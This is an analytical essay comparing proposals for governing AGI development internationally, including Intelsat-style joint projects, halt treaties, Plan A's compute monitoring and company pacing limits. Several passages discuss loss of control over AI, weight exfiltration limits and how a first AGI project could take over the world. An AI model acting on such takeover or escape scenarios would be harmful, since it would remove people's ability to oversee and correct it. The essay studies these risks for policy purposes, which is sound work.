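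MacAskill has since become more hesitant. In Forethought's newsletter edition, he says he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software would be fairly muted, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly, whose main purpose is to buy time for safety work during very fast progress. Leaving development to companies, as Bostrom also proposes, would then look better. MacAskill does not plan to continue the work, but he thinks a detailed design is worth having in case a shock suddenly makes politicians want one.

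### The history of Intelsat

The voting scheme comes from Intelsat, a precedent that MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar examined in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. He accepted their proposals for a Moon landing and a global satellite network. The United States was already ahead in communications satellites, and it hoped to win over developing countries by offering them the service. It also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which was planning a system that would mainly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with foreign partners.

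American officials kept the United Nations out of the talks because they expected Soviet delays and a demand for one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964, only two years after Congress acted.

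Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The negotiators estimated these quotas from international telephone traffic. According to *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a legal note, the United States began with 61 per cent. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2, and twelve other countries shared the rest. Later members could take at most 17 per cent in total, reducing all the original quotas in proportion, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1 per cent, probably by mistake, because the same dilution would then have taken the United States just below half.

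For important decisions, Intelsat required a margin over the largest member's votes rather than a two-thirds majority. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) lists fourteen matters on which the winning side needed at least 12.5 votes more than the United States, the largest member, held. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for certain decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with those three allies, even if all of Europe objected. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

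Intelsat's older rule, which required a margin of 12.5 votes above the largest member's own, would protect the allies in an AGI project better than MacAskill's two-thirds of the vote. Under such a rule, the largest member always needs someone else's support, no matter how many shares lack votes. The margin would have to be smaller than 12.5 in an AGI project, because the eight allies would have only 15 votes between them and would need to be almost unanimous to supply it. Intelsat's rule covered fourteen matters, including the main categories of the budget and the manager's pay. The AGI draft leaves both of these to a simple majority, and therefore to the United States.

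COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build it. The agreement required COMSAT to buy the best equipment at the best price and, when bids were equally good, to spread the contracts among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. The first satellite was launched in April 1965. By 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

The interim agreement included a promise to negotiate a permanent one, which American officials correctly expected to be less favourable to them. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over the following years, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. The Soviet Union had launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat lost more business to its own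 members' domestic and regional satellites, and then to fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War the United States had less interest in using satellites to win friends, and Intelsat was privatised in 2001.

### How far AGI resembles a satellite network

Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a commanding lead in an important technology may choose to share ownership of it. The United States had the money and the rockets to build the satellite network by itself, but it needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory and to reserve radio frequencies. A network it had imposed would also have been poor propaganda. The United States depends on its allies more heavily for AI, because they provide parts of the chip supply chain that it cannot yet replace. Forethought expects this to help the allies get better terms. It could also slow the negotiations, since Europe's weak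 position was one reason the Intelsat talks went so quickly in the 1960s.

Military use is a larger difference. Intelsat's members had free access to all its inventions and technical data, which the United States could tolerate because armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications. Military and civilian uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model, because the same system that writes commercial software might also plan cyberattacks. MacAskill and Hadshar think that a small membership, with full technical access only for founders, would make this manageable. Governments also know less about AI than they knew about satellites in the 1960s, when they had done much of the research themselves and the American government controlled every launcher that Intelsat could use. Today companies own nearly all the AI chips and employ most of the experts.

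The Intelsat analogy is weakest on excluding competitors, the point that matters most for safety. Rival satellite networks cost Intelsat money but endangered nobody, so its founders had no need to stop outsiders from building them, and the Soviet Union was free to launch Intersputnik. An AGI project would need to prevent rival projects, at least for a while. Intelsat's near-monopoly of more than a decade came mostly from its technical lead. The precedent therefore supports MacAskill's plan for shared ownership much better than it supports his ban.

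The promise to renegotiate may also be worth less this time. European governments accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected the American lead to shrink and their own bargaining position to improve. Under the AGI draft, the permanent arrangements would come within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If an intelligence explosion happened before then, the United States might no longer need its allies' money, researchers or chip-making machines when it renegotiated. The allies would do better to insist on strong voting rights at the start, while the United States still needs their contributions.

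### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield models an American-led project mainly on the partnership that produced the F-35 fighter. A private company, Lockheed Martin, leads that programme for the United States, and allies share the cost in three tiers. Allies that pay more get more of the technology, better chances to bid for contracts and earlier delivery. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

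His partnership would give the allies less formal power than MacAskill's. He considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, and by votes partly weighted by contribution, but expects the United States to reject all of them because they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Washington would instead consult the allies and make the final decision, and the allies could object or leave. The data centres would be on American soil, protected by American security agencies, whereas half of MacAskill's would be abroad.

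The threat to leave is strongest at the beginning, while the project still needs the allies' money and equipment. Once the project had trained a very capable model, a departing ally might take little that the United States still wanted. Belfield mentions an arrangement that would help, in which the project transfers finished weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which run the model there under supervision. An ally with a working copy would be harder to ignore, although each copy would also be another target for thieves.

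Companies inside the alliance would still be allowed to train frontier models. If the pilot project went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a set period. Everyone else would get them later and remain about a generation behind. This would be easier to pass into law than a moratorium, but it would take effect slowly because companies would keep the chips they already owned. Like MAGIC's cap on compute, it would also become much less effective if better algorithms allowed frontier training with far less compute, as Belfield acknowledges.

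Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. He puts a national project first for security and a private one first for feasibility, on which the allied project comes last. These are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The allied project's first place for resistance to misuse is hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan. He expects an allied project to be safer partly because it would include several decision-makers, yet he also expects one government to make the decisions. Consultation would still help, since an American president could not easily hide a reckless plan from allies who had to be told about it, but it would not stop a president willing to go ahead openly.

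### A European developer among several

The Brussels think tank behind the €35 billion estimate has since proposed how a European laboratory might be governed. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes admitting the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would have a representative on the governing board. Votes would be weighted partly by investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed technology to outsiders.

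No member would have anything like the American majority in MacAskill's plan. This is easier to arrange in Europe because no European country has a lead like America's to protect. The board would appoint an executive director to run the laboratory day to day. Two panels of independent experts would give advice, one on the laboratory's mission and the other on scaling and deployment. Petropoulos and colleagues also want the members to agree in advance on stricter controls that would take effect when the models reached certain capabilities, so that they don't have to design those controls under great pressure.

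Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to be one of "multiple centers of innovation" in the world, but it could still help bring about an allied project. Belfield suggests a large European programme could form the core of a joint effort without the United States, combining Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian researchers. He regards this as a distant second-best for the allies, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection. But having even a doubtful alternative would improve the allies' chances of being offered votes in an American-led project, instead of just consultation.

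### Leaving China out

The main objection to an allied project is that it might provoke the race it was meant to end. The project's monopoly is supposed to gain time, and China is the country most able to prevent that by continuing its own frontier work. Belfield argues that a rival that could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten escalating coercion, which might include cyberattacks, blockades or strikes. MacAskill imagines that even friendly countries might threaten to attack data centres if the United States pursued AGI alone. A Chinese government with no share in the project would have at least as much reason to do so.

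MacAskill would invite China to join, though not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. If China bought all 23 shares on offer, it would have about a quarter of the votes, which is too few to block a major decision, and it would not count towards the six founders. It would also have to stop training frontier models on its own. In return it would get profits, the right to buy advanced chips and some influence. China would probably refuse this offer unless it expected to lose the race.

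Belfield would leave China out because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high. He disagrees with Goldstein and Salib, calling a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. To reduce the danger of conflict, he proposes verification. An allied project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. It could share some of this with China, along with edited results of safety tests, without revealing how to build the model. It might even admit inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. Belfield adds that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project with many partners, because the partners would be hard to recruit to a secret plan.

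This answers the fear of secret preparations fairly well. It does less to address the fear of permanent inferiority, since accurate reports of an opponent's progress towards superintelligence might be more alarming than no reports. Verification would reassure China only if it confirmed that the project was keeping to limits China found acceptable, and the United States would presumably want similar limits on China in return. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until last. By then, China would have had years to build up its own programme in response, and the United States would have a larger lead to give up. An earlier agreement would probably be easier to reach, even if it covered much less.

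## Proposals for shared rules or many developers instead

Governments can agree on limits to AI development without building anything together, and many people who want international control think they should. Their best argument is that a joint laboratory would itself depend on such limits. In MAGIC, for example, the laboratory is safer than today's companies largely because nobody else may do the same work. Without that ban, it would only be one more competitor. Governments that could agree on the ban and enforce it would already have ended the race, so they would have little need to put the most powerful technology in one place, where someone might seize it.

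There are also practical arguments for shared rules. Merging rival companies would be hard, whereas governments create new regulators fairly often. The European Union set up its AI Office, which oversees the makers of general-purpose models, without much trouble. Inspectors can also work without gathering every developer's secrets in one place. A joint laboratory would mainly supply research, but those who favour rules think the real shortage is of political will and enforcement.

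These arguments are strong against a laboratory without a ban but weaker against MAGIC, because Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to develop safer designs while the ban lasts, and nobody would have that job under a ban alone.

### Red lines first, then inspectors

A *red line* is something that no AI developer may do, whatever its reasons, such as letting AI systems redesign themselves without supervision. The idea has wide support, at least in public statements. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to define when they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Li Qiang, China's premier, has said that there should be a line AI development must not cross. At a summit in India in 2026, Altman and Hassabis called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for enforceable red lines.

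The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards, which governments put into national law, and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. An AI counterpart would do much the same for data centres and training runs. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants such an agency and a non-proliferation treaty alongside his allied project. He would build on what governments already have, including summits every six to twelve months and national institutes that test models. The aim is to assure governments that nobody is carrying out an unsafe, insecure or secret frontier training run without their knowledge. An agency is therefore compatible with a joint project, and the allies would probably need the agency anyway if they wanted China to believe their promises.

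Many advocates of red lines want governments to agree on the lines first and set up the inspection body afterwards. Countries protected the ozone layer in roughly this order. They signed a general convention in 1985, added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and then tightened them as the science improved. Advocates also cite nuclear history, but it fits less well because the IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

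The harder problem is measuring how dangerous an AI model is. Every nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, but they have no such direct measure for AI. A red line about what a model can do depends on tests, which may miss the danger. A limit on compute is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and attach monitoring devices to them, but it restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones.

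### An agreement to halt the path to superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a draft treaty with limits based on compute. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps only a couple of years unless they made everyone else comply.

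The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same cap that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so companies would have to train with much less computation than they already used, although people could keep using existing models. Intelligence services and police would track down existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (worth about half a million dollars in 2025) or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

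At first, an owner who obeyed the limit on chips could hardly break the ban on large training runs. Sixteen H100s, if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips would need a little over two months to train a model as capable as one that takes them five years today. If the trend continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

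This is why the treaty would also ban research that would improve training methods for general AI or undermine verification. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think this ban is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. It would still be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a researcher can carry a better algorithm in his head.

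The plan also depends on an early start. Once somebody has trained a model that can automate AI research, a ban on training is not enough, and governments must also control how people use the model. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty mainly for the easier situation, before such a model exists. If OpenAI's forecast of partly automated research by March 2028 is right, governments have little time to negotiate.

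An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members could use diplomacy and sanctions first, then disrupt the work by other means. Critics might fear that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight.

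The proposed conditions for lifting the halt may include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The halt could therefore end in something like the joint laboratory it was meant to replace, but the laboratory would come after the safety research instead of before it, and governments would have had years to decide who should run it.

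### Open global investment

Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, assumes that companies will keep building AGI and asks how the rest of the world could share in owning them. In his fullest example, an American company sells shares to the public worldwide, including to rival governments, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The American government regulates the company and promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Foreign investors get a share of the profits and some votes, which gives them a reason to want the company to succeed rather than to sabotage it. The model works with one favoured company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them.

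Bostrom thinks this would be fairer than a project owned by one government, and supports the claim with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans shared a national project equally and the other 95.8 per cent of humanity had no share, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

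This comparison is better evidence about profits than about control. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the third could include shares for the founders. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. The numbers are only an illustration, and Bostrom would like votes to be spread widely too, but his scheme would let a company share its profits with the whole world while very few people controlled its decisions.

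The host government could block a dangerous product, or halt work on stronger models until the company met safety standards. Other countries would have less direct influence, but they could buy shares, regulate sales in their own markets, or seize data centres on their territory as a last resort. Bostrom also describes a system in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and the company's data centres run only while enough of them keep sending approval. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, any six could shut down the data centres by withholding approval. He intends the system to protect investors against an American government that broke its promises, but it could also protect the public if the countries were allowed to use it for safety.

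Bostrom has two main doubts about a CERN for AGI. Staff from all over the world would make spying hard to prevent, and the project would not end competition unless every capable country agreed to stop its own work. Countries willing to agree to that, he adds, might also be willing to stop in favour of a company they partly owned, though he concedes that they might find it easier to give way to a joint project than to an American firm. The main attraction of his own model is that it relies almost entirely on what already exists. For the same reason, it does little to slow anyone down unless governments add their own rules.

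### How Plan A works

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines strict limits on AI with many developers. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence leads to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario describes Plan A, which is what the group thinks governments should do instead. American leaders make good decisions in it because the group wants to show the best course, while other countries act as the group expects they would in reality. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". Even with the plan's slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

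Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* explains a scenario he helped write, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies can design advanced chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors from both countries can watch where new chips go. The governments trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres, which the other side may inspect. The group behind the scenario estimates that this process would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

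After a pause in training, companies resume under a ceiling on their models' capabilities, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries stop at AI as good as the best human experts, and many of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Superintelligence follows in 2040. The group prefers this to a longer halt because it expects treaties to collapse eventually, as the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia did. It also calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need a little over a decade to become decisive. The group concedes that a permanent halt might look better to someone who thought the deal would last.

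The most original part of the AI Futures Project's plan is "total research transparency". Companies would publish nearly everything about how they trained their models, including code, methods and experiments, but could keep conversations with customers private. Outside scientists could find dangerous practices or hidden biases, and a company would gain little from a risky new method that competitors could copy immediately. Weaker companies would catch up, and dozens of them, in several countries, would reach the frontier. The AI Futures Project wants this because it regards a monopoly on AI as one of the dangers.

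The weights would stay secret, because a covert project or a terrorist could use them. The plan would limit data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, could still leak out in under twelve days. The limit therefore helps mainly if somebody notices what is leaving, so the plan would make the record of outgoing data public. Methods would leak much more than weights. The group roughly guesses that about two-thirds of new algorithms would reach covert projects, compared with about a seventh under the strictest secrecy it considered. It accepts these leaks because it fears badly informed regulators more than secret projects.

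A further problem is that the world would go on building data centres during the slow decade. If the deal then broke down, the race would resume with far more compute and go even faster. The plan's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", which means each side can ensure that the other loses the data centres it built after the deal. Each side would either give its rival control of a switch or build the data centres where the rival could easily seize them. In the scenario, as quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal fails, American and Canadian forces move in, and China destroys its own machines so that the Americans can't take them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

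Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, and that vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first or to destroy them in response to a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side has weapons that would survive a first strike. The plan's defenders could answer that a country gains nothing by striking first if both sides lose their machines. That holds only if both economies depend on AI about equally, since a country that depended on it less might gain from the destruction.

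In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. He thinks that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent. He now believes the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules.

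### Disputes between the two governments

Plan A has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the author's blog and the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the plan only half a deal, with detailed arrangements for monitoring and destroying compute but no procedure for deciding what companies may do with it.

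The critic's main example comes from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. This could be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine the safety tests companies run before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American ones want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. More generally, countries in the scenario ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

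The critic argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid letting the stronger side settle every dispute, and that there is no particular reason to expect the stronger side to be right about AI safety. Two governments about to put their economies at each other's mercy would want to know how a disagreement would be handled before it led to destruction. The critic doubts that the lack of a procedure for this is an accident, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would let a third country cast the deciding vote.

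One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better than power politics and said the group might work on it later. He conceded that governments would have to muddle through case by case, but said that public research and the threat to compute would still make this a significant improvement on the present.

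The critic answered that the missing procedure could stop governments from signing. The danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, but a leader who signed would be giving a rival a definite way to cripple the country's economy, which the rival might use for reasons unrelated to AI. The threat would also be harder to confirm than a nuclear attack, because missiles are visible on radar, while experts would disagree about whether a leap in AI was dangerous.

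The author is probably right that the deal would be better than nothing if it lasted, and the critic is right that the gap makes it less likely to begin or to last. The gap may be easier to fill than either of them suggests. Two equal parties don't need a deciding vote if they settle in advance what happens when they disagree. For example, they could agree that any new training method stays illegal until both approve it. The shared ceiling on capability already works much like this. Under that rule, the Chinese company in the 2031 case would have had to wait, and no president would have needed to threaten anyone. But either government could also hold up the other's industry for bad reasons.

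### The discretion that rules leave

Even under that rule, someone would have to decide whether a method was new and whether to approve it. The other plans also require such judgments. An official has to judge whether a model has crossed a red line, and may do so in secret. For instance, an executive order of June 2026 has the US National Security Agency define a classified threshold for AI's abilities in cyberattack, which is shared with developers. Under the halt agreement, the governments on the Executive Council would have to judge whether alignment research had succeeded. Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations. He argues that the faster events move, the more they will depend on "the values and competence of the specific individuals" in key positions.

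Shared rules do change what those individuals control. A corrupt inspector can approve a dangerous training run or block a rival's, but he does not control the resulting AI, whereas the director of a joint laboratory might. A regulator's foolish decision may also be easier to discover when other governments and companies can see the same evidence, as they could under Plan A.

However, monitoring can itself become a source of power. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic warns that Plan A would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. The plan would allow complete privacy on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute worldwide, and up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without it. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that he expected worse surveillance under most of the alternatives.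 But he had no way to stop governments from dropping their promises about privacy while keeping the rest of the deal.

### Company leaders' proposals to set the pace

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made public commitments on slowing AI development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses these commitments. Amodei opposes a general pause. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

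OpenAI's proposal is more ambitious and less definite. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that the companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

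As a common measure they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Better models score lower, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks and can make it far more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

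The main difference from a joint project is that each company would keep its own models, staff, secrets and profits, and would still compete with the others below the limits. Because the limits would not require a merger or a treaty first, they might come into force years before a joint laboratory could open. However, a company that stayed just below them could move ahead quickly if the agreement failed.

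The same people would also stay in charge. Amodei's law would at least give a government power to stop them. Altman and Brockman want the whole industry to accept limits so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and they say OpenAI's own pause in September hurt its competitive position. However, Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until someone settles those points, each company would judge its own safeguards.

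### The proposals compared

The proposals differ most over who may build frontier AI. They contain much less detail on how to choose the people in charge, and those that keep existing companies mostly leave their current leaders in place.

| Proposal | Exclusivity | Members | Who decides | Who can stop the work | Selecting leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | One laboratory, with a ban elsewhere above a compute cap | All states that sign | No board or voting rule | Unnamed overseers | Criteria for researchers, none for leaders |
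| Merger (Brundage) | One main project; smaller ones continue | Companies and countries, eventually all | Many people, some chosen at random | The project, if its lead allows | Power to replace leaders after a serious breach |
| Joint laboratory under a treaty (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Only the laboratory may do very high-risk work; nobody may do extreme-risk work | States that join | A council, commission and agency | Presumably the same bodies | Presumably the same bodies |
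| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | Members stop frontier training outside the project | Nine founders, then others | The US on most matters; two-thirds of votes and of founders on major ones | The US; other founders if it accepts kill switches | Simple majority, so the US |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | None at first; partnership gets the best chips | The US and allies, without China | Washington, after consulting allies | Washington; allies can only object or leave | Presumably Washington |
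| European laboratory (Petropoulos and colleagues) | None | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Board with weighted votes | The board, using controls agreed in advance | Board appoints the director |
| Red lines and inspectors | None; every developer obeys the lines | As many states as possible | Governments, advised by inspectors | National governments | Companies keep theirs; governments would appoint the agency's head |
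| Halt agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Nobody may train above 10²⁴ operations | The US and China, then as many states as possible | Executive Council | Member states, by sanctions or disruption if necessary | Member governments choose their own representatives |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | One company or several | Investors worldwide | Company directors, within the host government's rules | Host government; perhaps other countries holding keys | Shareholders, possibly with extra votes for founders |
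| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Dozens of companies under one ceiling | The US and China; others have little say | The two governments, by bargaining | Each government at home; either can end the deal and trigger destruction of compute | Companies and governments keep their own |
| Pacing law (Amodei) | None; existing companies continue | The country that passes the law | Government and company leaders | Government | Companies keep their own |
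| Limits on superintelligence (Altman and Brockman, in Constantin) | None; existing companies continue | Companies that agree | Companies, with society setting the overall aim | No outside body named | Companies keep their own |

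## The argument that the outcome depends on the people in charge

The lack of detail about how to choose the people in charge would be a serious gap if a single project's safety depended mainly on them. The argument that it would runs roughly as follows:

1. A monopoly removes the rivals who could expose a mistake or correct it.
2. The first project to build AGI may be able to decide what happens next for the whole world.
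3. Nobody can write the hardest decisions into a treaty in advance, such as when to pause and whether the evidence of safety is good enough.
4. So the judgement and motives of a few people settle the result.

The conclusion can be read as a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that the people in charge almost entirely determine whether the outcome is good or disastrous, whatever the treaty says. The weak claim is that they matter more than the head of any one company does when several companies are competing. The weak claim would still be a reason to choose them very carefully, but it allows that rules, inspectors and luck also affect the outcome.

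### Rivals as a check on mistakes

When an AI company makes a mistake today, its competitors may notice, and a researcher whose warnings it ignores can go and work for one of them. Under MAGIC's monopoly and secrecy rules, no competitor could notice its mistakes, and a researcher it ignored would have no rival to join. A wrong theory about why its models were safe could go uncorrected for years, because everyone able to test it would work for the people who believed it.

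Competition is a weaker check than this suggests, because AI companies also hide much of their research from each other. Cotra (2026) wrote *Total research transparency would be nice* just after spending months running a joint effort to inform the public about the risk of loss of control at AI companies. That effort would have been unnecessary if competition reliably exposed mistakes. She likes Plan A's research transparency, which would also let outsiders run the companies' experiments themselves.

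A single project would weaken outside criticism even if its leaders welcomed it. The project could publish its methods and test results, as Brundage wants, but outsiders could not repeat its largest experiments, because the ban on frontier training would apply to them. They might find errors in the project's account of a training run, but they would have to trust the reported results.

Rivals are more useful for exposing mistakes than for correcting them. If a company sells an unreliable chatbot, a competitor can sell a better one, but no competitor can undo a loss of control over an AI. Rivals also cause some mistakes by making each other hurry. A monopoly mainly loses the chance to have rivals correct its smaller errors, which might have taught its leaders to be more careful before the dangerous stage.

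### The power of the first project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it. If alignment is possible, somebody has to decide which instructions the AI should follow. The obvious arrangement is to let the project's governing board make the final decision, which would give the board control of this AI and its successors. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project itself would then decide whether to give power back.

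Forethought says this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project relies on outsiders, all of which are unknown. The note calls an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but also describes a future in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. MacAskill's later doubts about an intelligence explosion make that future more plausible.

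Speed matters partly because it determines how many chances other people get to intervene. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates from *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to the scenario that presents Plan A. The estimated time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over the world is about one year if companies race and about six years under Plan A. A council that met four times a year would meet about four times during the race and about 24 times under Plan A.

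The people in charge of a monopoly would partly set this speed. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a list of suggestions for further research, gives the AI Futures Project's best guess that a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. A director who cut the project's research compute that far might therefore stretch a one-year intelligence explosion to between 3.5 and 8 years. The faster the leaders went, the less time other people would have to overrule them and the more final their decisions would be.

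An international project would also be harder to restrain from outside than a company or a national project. A government can watch a company and take it over if the company becomes too powerful. If one government runs a project, other countries can threaten war or refuse to sell it parts for making chips. But if an international project's members included most of the strong military powers and the whole chip supply chain, few outsiders could make such threats. Broad membership is one of the main attractions of an international project, but it would also make the project's decisions harder to reverse.

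As a remedy, Forethought proposes dividing control among several democratic governments. Its note illustrates the benefit with a simple model in which each country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If *n* countries would have to conspire, the chance that all their leaders are willing is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four countries.

The model underestimates the risk when the conspirators can choose their partners. Under MacAskill's rule for major decisions, the United States would need any five of its eight fellow founders. The formula gives 0.2⁶, or about 0.006 per cent, but the chance that the American leader and at least five of the other eight are willing is about 0.2 per cent, more than 30 times as high. The model also assumes that the leaders' motives are independent, whereas a war or a popular authoritarian movement could affect many of them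 at once. On ordinary decisions the United States would need no partners, and the risk would return to 20 per cent. Dividing control still greatly reduces the risk on major decisions, provided that each government can refuse in practice.

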